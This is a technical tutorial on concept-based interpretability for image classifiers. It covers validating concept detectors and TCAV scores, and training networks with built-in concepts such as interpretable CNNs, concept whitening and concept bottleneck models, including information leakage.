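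## Checking that an attached detector found the intended concept

A horse detector that gives the right answer on 85% of its test images may still be responding to grass, because most photographs of horses also show grass. Even if it does respond to horses, the network may not use that information when it classifies an image. An engineer can check the detector's accuracy with ordinary test images, but needs other tests to find out whether it responds to the concept itself and whether the network uses the information the detector reads.

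### Detectors trained only on false alarms

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built accurate detectors without using any pictures of the concept. They used a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind of object, they took four steps.

1. Train a standard detector by logistic regression on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
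2. Run it on more images without the object until it has wrongly reported the object in 50 of them.
3. Train a second detector to separate these 50 false alarms from the original 50 images without the object.
4. Test both detectors on the same new images, 100 with the object and 100 without it.

The standard detectors were right 81% of the time on average, and the detectors trained on false alarms were right 74% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the detectors trained on false alarms achieved about three quarters of the standard detectors' improvement over guessing, even though they had never been shown the object. The two directions for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

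The accuracy figures are good evidence that a detector can score well by responding to things that accompany or resemble an object. The similarity figure is weaker evidence, because the two detectors would be somewhat similar whatever the standard detector had learned. The second detector's task is to separate the standard detector's false alarms from its original negatives. The standard detector already does this perfectly, since the false alarms all score above its threshold and the negatives all score below it. Repeating the procedure with a detector trained on random labels would show how much similarity to expect for this reason alone.

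Another difference is that the false alarms for cars tended to show roads and buildings, while those for dogs seem to have included other animals, which look like dogs. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of a standard detector's response comes from the background.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also took each standard direction and subtracted the part it shared with the false-alarm direction. This made the plants and road much fainter in the image synthesised for "car". Adding the false alarms to the negative examples and training again is simpler and may work just as well.

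### Why the training images can't settle it

Logistic regression separated all 148 training sets perfectly, as it usually can when a detector has more weights than training images. The detector had 100,352 weights (one for each activation, for an image 224 pixels square) and was trained on only 100 images. Each image imposes one condition on the weights, so there are almost always infinitely many sets of weights that classify every training image correctly. Some rely on manes and muzzles, some on grass and some on chance patterns.

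The solution the engineer gets depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights in small steps, tends towards the solution with the widest gap between the two groups. Adam, a popular variant, gives noticeably different weights. Averaging each activation map leaves one weight per filter, but there are still far more weights than images. Collecting more images helps most if they show horses without grass and grass without horses.

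### Where the detector finds its evidence

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose a simple map of the places in an image that raise the detector's score. At each position, the program multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds an equal share of the bias. Here is an invented horse detector with a bias of −0.4 and only four positions:

```
weighted activations    with the bias    horse mask
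0.3  -0.1               0.2  -0.2        0  0
0.9   0.7               0.8   0.6        1  0
```

The four values in the middle grid add up to the detector's score, 1.4. The program then enlarges and smooths the map and lays its positive values over the picture.

For "car", the standard detector's maps often highlighted wheels and the road beneath them. For "building", they highlighted the upper corners of the picture, possibly because visible sky suggests that a photograph was taken outdoors. Oddly, only the corners stood out, not the whole sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that padding, the zeros that convolutional layers add around the edges of an image, lets the network encode position. The focus on corners was hard to see in their other visualisations, and the highest-scoring photographs were generally less useful for finding spurious correlations.

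### Three kinds of alignment measure

Maps need someone to inspect them, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose three kinds of measure.

**Accuracy on hard cases.** They replaced the background of each test image with a random picture that lacked the concept. The standard detectors' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. The 82.9% comes from a later experiment that repeated the training five times. Some of the fall may be because pasted pictures look unnatural, and pasting horses onto other pastures would show how much.

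The **segmentation score** is the share of the map's positive values that lies on the object. In the invented example, it is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.5. The standard detectors averaged 0.16. If the evidence were spread evenly, the score would equal the object's share of the picture, so 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects were. Using the score to compare detectors on the same images is safer. A high value at one position may also come from something elsewhere in the image, because receptive fields in late layers cover most of it.

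**Robustness to augmentation.** The object stays in the picture when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background. If Δ*z* is the resulting change in activations and *v* is the detector's direction, scaled to length 1, the measure is

*R* = 1 − mean of |*v* · Δ*z*| / ‖Δ*z*‖.

A value of 1 means that the change does not affect the score. Every detector design had values above 0.9 for all four changes, but a meaningless detector would too. With 100,352 activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given change and would have a value of about 0.997. A high value is therefore little evidence that a detector found the intended concept, although a low value is a warning that it may not have.

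### Which designs did best

The table compares four designs. Detectors trained on masks learn to mark the object's position. The combined design averages the directions of the standard and mask-trained detectors. "Shared weights" means that each filter has the same weight at every position.

| Design | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
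| Standard | separate | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Standard | shared | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | separate | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Difference of means | shared | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Trained on masks | separate | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Trained on masks | shared | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Combined | separate | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 |
| Combined | shared | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

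Shared weights improved accuracy for every design, both on ordinary images and on random backgrounds. Masks helped most on random backgrounds but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The combined design with shared weights looks like the best compromise. A fifth design, which trained on both goals at once, did little better than the difference of means on random backgrounds. Even the best result on random backgrounds is less than 11 points above guessing, so none of these designs solves the problem.

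The standard and mask-trained detectors became steadily more accurate with more training images, up to the largest set tested, which had 250 positive examples. The difference of means did well with few images but then stopped improving. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, one picture of a horse on a beach barely changes the average, but logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit that picture.

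All these figures come from one network, one dataset and objects with clear outlines. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used no penalty on large weights, which engineers often add when they have so few images. It is unknown whether the results hold for textures, scenes and newer networks, or whether thousands of varied images would close the gap.

### Random labels, new samples and other datasets

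A random-label control shows how accurate a detector is when it has no concept to learn. The engineer shuffles the training labels, trains as before and tests on new images with their true labels. Test accuracy should scatter around 50%. Repeating this a hundred times gives the range of accuracies that chance produces, and the real detector's accuracy should be well above that range.

A control task is a stricter test because it gives the detector an arbitrary rule that also holds for new images, such as counting cats, bridges and lamps as positive and dogs, boats and chairs as negative. If the detector learns this rule nearly as well as it learns "horse", its accuracy on "horse" is weak evidence that the layer represents horses in particular. Neither control exposes a spurious correlation, because a horse detector that relies on grass could pass both.

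Retraining a detector with new negative images shows whether its direction is stable. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that the variance of a detector's CAV falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random negatives, and supports this with experiments on images, text and tables. Using four times as many negatives should therefore halve the typical deviation. A stable vector may still be wrong, because every run can learn the same unintended feature, such as grass in the positive images.

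Changing the whole dataset is a stronger test. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained detectors for 32 concepts on a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, once with photographs from ADE20K and once with photographs from Pascal, both parts of Broden. The detectors worked well on their own datasets, with mean AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated, with a mean cosine similarity below 0.1 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). For "rock" it was −0.02. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the datasets' contents differ. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

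However, different vectors don't always mean different behaviour. If two filters always have the same activation, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores on every image, although their cosine similarity is 0. Training detectors on two samples from the same dataset would show how much the vectors differ even when the dataset doesn't change. Testing each detector on the other dataset's images is more informative. If accuracy falls sharply, the detector probably relied on something peculiar to its own dataset.

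### Testing whether the network uses the concept

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures whether moving a layer's activations in the concept's direction would raise a class score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define the sensitivity of class *k* for an image *x* as a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*ₖ · *v*,

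where ∇*h*ₖ shows how fast the class score changes with each activation, and *v* is the CAV. The clock detector from the previous section had the CAV (0.79, −0.52, 0.33). If the gradient of the "railway station" score for one picture is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), the sensitivity is

(0.5 × 0.79) + (0.1 × −0.52) + (−0.3 × 0.33) = 0.24.

A small step towards "clock" would therefore raise the station score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 80 out of 100 station pictures, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 suggests that it tends to lower the class's score.

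Even a random set of images produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set of negative images each time. They then use a *t*-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for the zebra class, but the score was not significantly different from 0.5.

A useful addition is to replace the concept images with random photographs too and compare the real scores with the scores of these random concepts, because a single random direction can score very high. After the last convolutional layer, a ResNet only averages each map and takes a weighted sum, so the gradient of a class score is the same for every image. Any direction in that layer therefore scores either 0 or 1 (unless the sensitivity is exactly zero), and a random direction has about an even chance of scoring 1.

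The best evidence for TCAV in the original paper comes from networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The share of wrong captions varied between networks, so the captions were more useful for classification in some than in others. Kim and colleagues estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it without captions, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed these estimates. However, the concepts in this experiment, a picture and a printed word, were very different from each other.

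Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a step towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds for about 70% of dog photographs, but raised the scores of most other classes for only about 50%. Their imperfect directions therefore still captured something about dogs. In several late layers, however, dog breeds didn't stand out. Accuracy tends to rise in later layers, so the most accurate layer may not be the best one for TCAV.

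### What a high TCAV score does not prove

If the "car" direction also contains road, a high score for minivans may be due to the road. Repeating the training 500 times doesn't help, because every run uses the same concept images. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is statistically clearly different from 0.5 but may not matter in practice. A small step along the CAV may also lead to activations that no real image produces.

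Recent criticism adds that the scores can be unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of a TCAV score may not shrink as the number of negatives grows, even though the CAV itself settles down. When a sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can switch its sign and so change a whole vote. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace each vote with a number between 0 and 1. They divide the sensitivity by its standard deviation, which they estimate from the variability of the CAV, and convert the result *t* to Φ(*t*), the share of a normal distribution that lies below *t*. Here are two invented training runs for the same four images:

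| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* in run A | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | |
| Votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Smooth votes | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| *t* in run B | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 | |
| Votes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Smooth votes | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The ordinary score halves between the runs, while the smooth one barely changes. Schnoor and colleagues also recommend training one CAV on all the images instead of dividing them among many CAVs and averaging the scores, because each CAV is noisier when trained on fewer images. Their method makes the score more repeatable, but it can't correct a direction that contains road. It also doesn't measure importance, because with enough images the standard deviation becomes so small that even a trivial effect gets a vote close to 1.

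Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, object more broadly that detectors and CAVs examine one concept at a time, so they assign importance to anything correlated with what the network really uses. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artificial microscope mark, then added the mark to the test images. As they made it more common in pictures of melanoma, a linear detector assigned the mark up to 12% of the total importance of 18 concepts and classes, although the classifier had never learned to use it. This can happen because the detector can partly predict the mark by recognising melanoma.

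ICON estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains, considering all the concepts and the correct answer together. If two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. In this test, it attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the mark. But when a network uses two correlated concepts, this rule may underestimate the weaker one. ICON also assumes that layers encode concepts linearly, and so far the comparisons come from its developers.

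One of Rane and colleagues' checks tests more directly whether a network uses the concept. A network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON's results suggested that it relied mainly on the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller training set may explain part of the drop, but the drop is consistent with ICON's results and is more convincing evidence than any score computed from activations alone.

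### A checklist in order of cost

The first four checks can reuse saved activations, while the last four need gradients, new images or a new network.

1. Look at the 50 strongest false alarms. If many share a background or a companion object, add more images like them to the negatives and train again.
2. Train with shuffled labels, then with several new samples of negatives. The real detector should clearly beat the shuffled ones, and its scores on new images should change little between samples.
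3. Train a second detector on the false alarms. If it is nearly as accurate as the original, don't treat test accuracy as evidence that the detector responds to the concept.
4. Draw maps for 20 correct detections and 20 false alarms, and check whether the evidence lies on the concept.
5. Compute TCAV scores for the classes of interest and compare them with the scores of at least 20 random concepts. Repeat this if a later check leads to a new detector.
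6. Test the detector on a second labelled dataset.
7. Collect 50 pictures of the concept in unusual places and 50 of its usual surroundings without it. A horse detector needs horses on beaches and empty pastures.
8. To find out whether the network uses the concept, edit it out of some images and measure the class scores, with control edits of other objects. If the decision is important enough, train the network again on data in which the concept and the class are unrelated, and compare it with a network trained on an equally large ordinary sample.

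## Training the network together with its concept detectors

A detector attached after training may use information that the network does not. An engineer who can retrain the network can build the concepts into it instead. Interpretable CNNs, concept whitening and concept bottleneck models do this by making particular filters or outputs represent one concept each. Explainer networks leave the trained network unchanged and put such filters in a second network beside it.

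### Pushing each filter towards one object part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a loss to every filter in the highest convolutional layers. The loss is low when a filter is active at a single place in images of one class and inactive in images of other classes. It compares the filter's *n* × *n* activation map with *n*² + 1 templates: one for each position where the object part could be, and one negative template for images that don't show the class.

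A position template is highest at the chosen position and falls to negative values further away. In a map eight positions wide, the values are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 at distances of zero to three steps, and −1 beyond that, all multiplied by a constant. The fit is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the template's value at its position. Suppose the template is centred on a cat's head, and ignore the constant. If a cat filter has an activation of 6 on the head and 0 elsewhere, the fit is 6. If it also has an activation of 4 on a leg five steps away, the fit drops to 6 − 4 = 2.

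The loss for one filter is the negative mutual information between its maps *x* and the templates *T*:

Loss = −Σ *p*(*T*) Σ *p*(*x* | *T*) log[*p*(*x* | *T*) / *p*(*x*)],

where *p*(*x* | *T*) grows exponentially with the fit. It is lowest when every map clearly matches exactly one template. A mask then multiplies each map by the template centred on its peak and sets negative results to zero, so the activation on the leg never reaches the next layer.

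Training needs only the usual class labels. These don't specify which part each filter should detect, so the engineer still has to find out by looking at images. Most of the filters responded to animals' heads.

Zhang and colleagues measured part interpretability as the share of images in which a filter's active area overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2. For six kinds of animal, the average rose from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16 and from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet. The comparison favours the new filters, because the mask had removed everything far from the peak before the measurement. Location instability avoids this problem by using only the position of the peak. It is the standard deviation of the distance between the peak and a landmark such as the head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. In VGG-16 it fell from 0.139 to 0.096, a real improvement, though the distance still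 varied by almost a tenth of the diagonal.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% when distinguishing one kind of animal from everything else, more than tripling its errors. Its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when distinguishing the six animals from one another, though some of this gain may have come from the extra convolutional layer in the interpretable networks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ResNets, because connections that skip layers mix several patterns in one map.

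### Teaching a second network to explain the first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, put the same kind of filter in a separate "explainer" network. It takes the activations of one layer of a trained network and sends them along two tracks, one with part filters and one with ordinary filters. It then combines the results:

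*x* = *p* *x*(parts) + (1 − *p*) *x*(ordinary).

From this mixture, two fully connected layers try to reproduce the trained network's later activations. The loss has three terms:

Loss = Σ *λ*ₗ‖*x*ₗ − *x*ₗ*‖² − *η* log *p* + Σ *λ*ᶠ Lossᶠ.

The first term penalises differences between the reconstruction *x*ₗ and the original activations *x*ₗ*, the second rewards a large *p*, and the third is the part loss for each filter. According to the paper, training needs no labels for parts or classes.

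For a VGG-16 trained on birds, location instability was 0.137 for the original filters and 0.049 for the explainer's. The difference was much smaller for a VGG-16 trained to classify six animals (0.128 and 0.109). To check how much information the explainer lost, Zhang and colleagues fed its reconstruction back into the trained network. The error in classifying the six animals rose from 2.03% to 2.17% for VGG-16 and from 5.95% to 6.97% for VGG-S, a smaller network.

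The bird explainer had a *p* of 0.96, but *p* is a mixing weight, and the loss directly rewards a high value. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks (extended abstract)* (2019) therefore overstates the result when it says that object parts can represent about 96% of the network's feature information. Switching off the ordinary track and measuring the error again would be a better test.

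An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that the trained network uses object parts. When Zhang and colleagues trained explainers on class labels instead of the original activations, two out of three made fewer errors than the network they were attached to. An explainer is evidently powerful enough to solve the task differently from the network.

### Aligning a layer's axes with concepts

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each filter's activations to a standard mean and spread. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one of these with a layer that also removes the correlations between filters. For the vector *z* of activations at one position, it computes

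*ψ*(*z*) = *W*(*z* − *μ*), with *W*ᵀ*W* = *Σ*⁻¹,

where *μ* is the mean and *Σ* the covariance matrix. Rotating the result leaves the filters uncorrelated, so the program is free to pick the rotation that suits the concepts. It looks for axes *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, all at right angles, that maximise

Σ *q*ⱼ · *m*ⱼ,

where *m*ⱼ is the average of *ψ*(*z*) over example images of concept *j*. Training alternates between the classification loss and this objective, with one update of the rotation every 20 batches.

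The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the main dataset. For networks that classify scenes, Chen and colleagues used objects cropped from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When they started from a trained network, one further pass through the data was enough. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 54.9% for a ResNet-50 and fell from 54.5% to 53.9% for a ResNet-18, the largest drop among four networks.

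The AUC of an axis measures how well it separates its concept from 79 others. The axes generally had higher AUCs than the best single filter or a CAV from the original network. The ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept averaged 0.94 in the original ResNet-18 and 0.35 after whitening. An ordinary loss for classifying the concepts reduced it only to 0.85.

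An axis is named after its example images, but it doesn't always detect what the name describes. With whitening in the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. In deeper layers, a picture of a sunset ranked highly on this axis, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect planes.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with concepts that occur together. Suppose a layer has two axes, and the averages are (3, 4) for "airplane" and (4, 3) for "sky". The best pair of perpendicular axes is (0, 1) for "airplane" and (1, 0) for "sky". Planes then average 4 on the "airplane" axis, but sky still averages 3 on the same axis. Chen and colleagues suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes instead.

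### Predicting the class only from concepts

A concept bottleneck model goes furthest. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, shrink one layer to a single output per concept, and the rest of the network predicts the class from those outputs alone. If *g* computes the concept outputs *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *f* predicts the class from them, the joint loss is

Loss = *L*(*f*(*ĉ*), *y*) + *λ* Σ *L*ⱼ(*ĉ*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ),

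where *y* is the true class and *c*ⱼ the true label for concept *j*. Sequential training fits *g* to the concept labels first and then fits *f* to the outputs of *g*. Independent training fits *f* to the true concept labels, so *f* sees the outputs of *g* only when the network is in use.

Every training image needs a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape:

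| Training | Error on species | Average error on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear detectors attached afterwards) |

On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It also lets people correct the network. If the network mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can change the bone-spur output, and the predicted grade changes with it. In simulations, such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

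The linear detectors' 9.3% error may not mean that a standard network holds much less information about the concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having them. A standard network names the right species 82.5% of the time, and the labels can then be looked up from the species. If the test labels follow the same rule, and half the labels are wrong whenever the species is wrong, the error is 0.175 × 0.5 = 8.75%. This is already lower than the linear detectors' error, and the actual figure would probably be lower still, because similar species probably share more than half their labels.

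### How other information leaks through a concept

The class prediction depends only on the concept outputs, but an output can carry more than its name suggests. Here are invented values for a "black wings" output:

| Species | True label | Output | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Gull | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Tern | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The output is right about the wings every time, yet its exact value also identifies the species. This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage as

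*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the four species are equally common, the true label *C* gives one bit of information about the species *Y*, and the output *Ĉ* gives two. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept's label in place of *Y*.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed leakage by training X-ray networks with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each network with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The jointly trained networks had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, while the predictors had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Training with all ten concepts together gave an error of 0.42, only slightly better than with one, so the single output must have carried far more information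 than its concept. In their figures, sequentially trained networks also had lower errors than the predictors for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09 grades, although Margeloiu and colleagues considered the two similar.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even with independent training. This is consistent with the output recognising the species, although they warn that such maps may not suit bottleneck models.

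In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two outputs. The true labels for both concepts are 0 on every image, so they can't help with this task. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

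This happens because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Even among images that are clearly not fours, this distance varies with the shape of the digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the outputs as a projection that compresses the image into a few numbers but keeps some of its structure.

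Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the bottleneck had outputs for only two. A classifier given the true labels of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when exactly one is present. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 because its two outputs had encoded the third concept.

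### Remedies and how they have fared

Several obvious remedies were incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled output to hold the missing concept, but it didn't always do so. They also tested concept whitening and could still predict each concept from the axes of the others. One reason is that uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if *x* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, even though *x* determines *x*².

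Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 removes the exact values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls networks that do this hard concept bottleneck models. In the bird example, rounding leaves only the one bit that the label should carry. Rounding protects less when there are many concepts, since ten yes-or-no outputs can divide images into 1,024 groups. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless rounded concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

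Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector, to recover the accuracy that a narrow bottleneck loses. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that these models generally leak a lot of information about the class. It also finds that correcting the concepts by hand can work well even in a model with severe leakage, so successful corrections aren't evidence that each output represents only the concept it is named after.

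Recent work has concentrated on measuring leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose an estimate based on mutual information, which they validated mainly on synthetic data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, using concepts discovered automatically and a single training run of each:

| Design | Leakage about the class | Leakage between concepts |
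|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design gets its near-zero score because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A low score therefore means little unless changing the concept outputs also changes the predicted class.

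Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has labelled "scales", a network limited to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. In his test on the bird photographs, networks that limit leakage lost more accuracy as he removed concepts. He proposes allowing leakage but training the network to give the right class when someone replaces every concept output with its true value. He reports that this preserves accuracy and the ability to make corrections.

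This argument is good if the aim is an accurate network that people can correct, but less convincing if the aim is to know what the answer was based on. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a network's predictions can't be fully explained even when there is no leakage. But when a network uses only the rounded outputs of its concept detectors, those outputs fully determine its answer, even if the answer is more often wrong.

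### Joint training or a frozen network

| Design | Extra labels | Original network unchanged | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on a frozen network | images with and without the concept | yes | the same features as before |
| Interpretable CNN | none | no | filters for parts that nobody has named |
| Explainer network | none | yes | the same features as before |
| Concept whitening | example images of each concept | no | named and unnamed axes |
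| Concept bottleneck | every concept for every training image | no | the concept outputs and whatever they leak |

Only the bottleneck forces the answer to pass through the named concepts, but people still don't choose how much each concept counts. In *TCNL*, Wang and Zhu (2022) trained a network to classify mammals through separate modules for head, torso, leg and shape. People gave the most weight to the head (0.44) and 0.18 to shape, while the network's weights were 0.22 for the head and 0.33 for shape.

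Retraining also produces a different network. A bottleneck model can't explain why an existing network mistook a husky for a wolf, even if it was trained on the same photographs and is similarly accurate, because it may use different features and make different mistakes. Concept whitening, for example, barely changed the ResNet-18's accuracy but greatly changed how similar the concepts looked in the layer, so its axes don't describe the original filters.

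It therefore makes sense to freeze the weights of an existing network and attach detectors to it. For a new network that people must be able to check or correct, a bottleneck with independent training and rounded outputs is a good starting point if concept labels are affordable. If the bottleneck reduces accuracy too much, the concept list is probably incomplete, and adding concepts is safer than leaving the outputs unrounded.

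Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that trains one simple classifier to predict the class from the true concept labels and another to predict it from the network's concept outputs. If the second does better on new images, the outputs carry information that the concepts don't. Repeating the test with one concept at a time is useful because a complete list of concepts may already predict the class so well that leakage can't improve the prediction.
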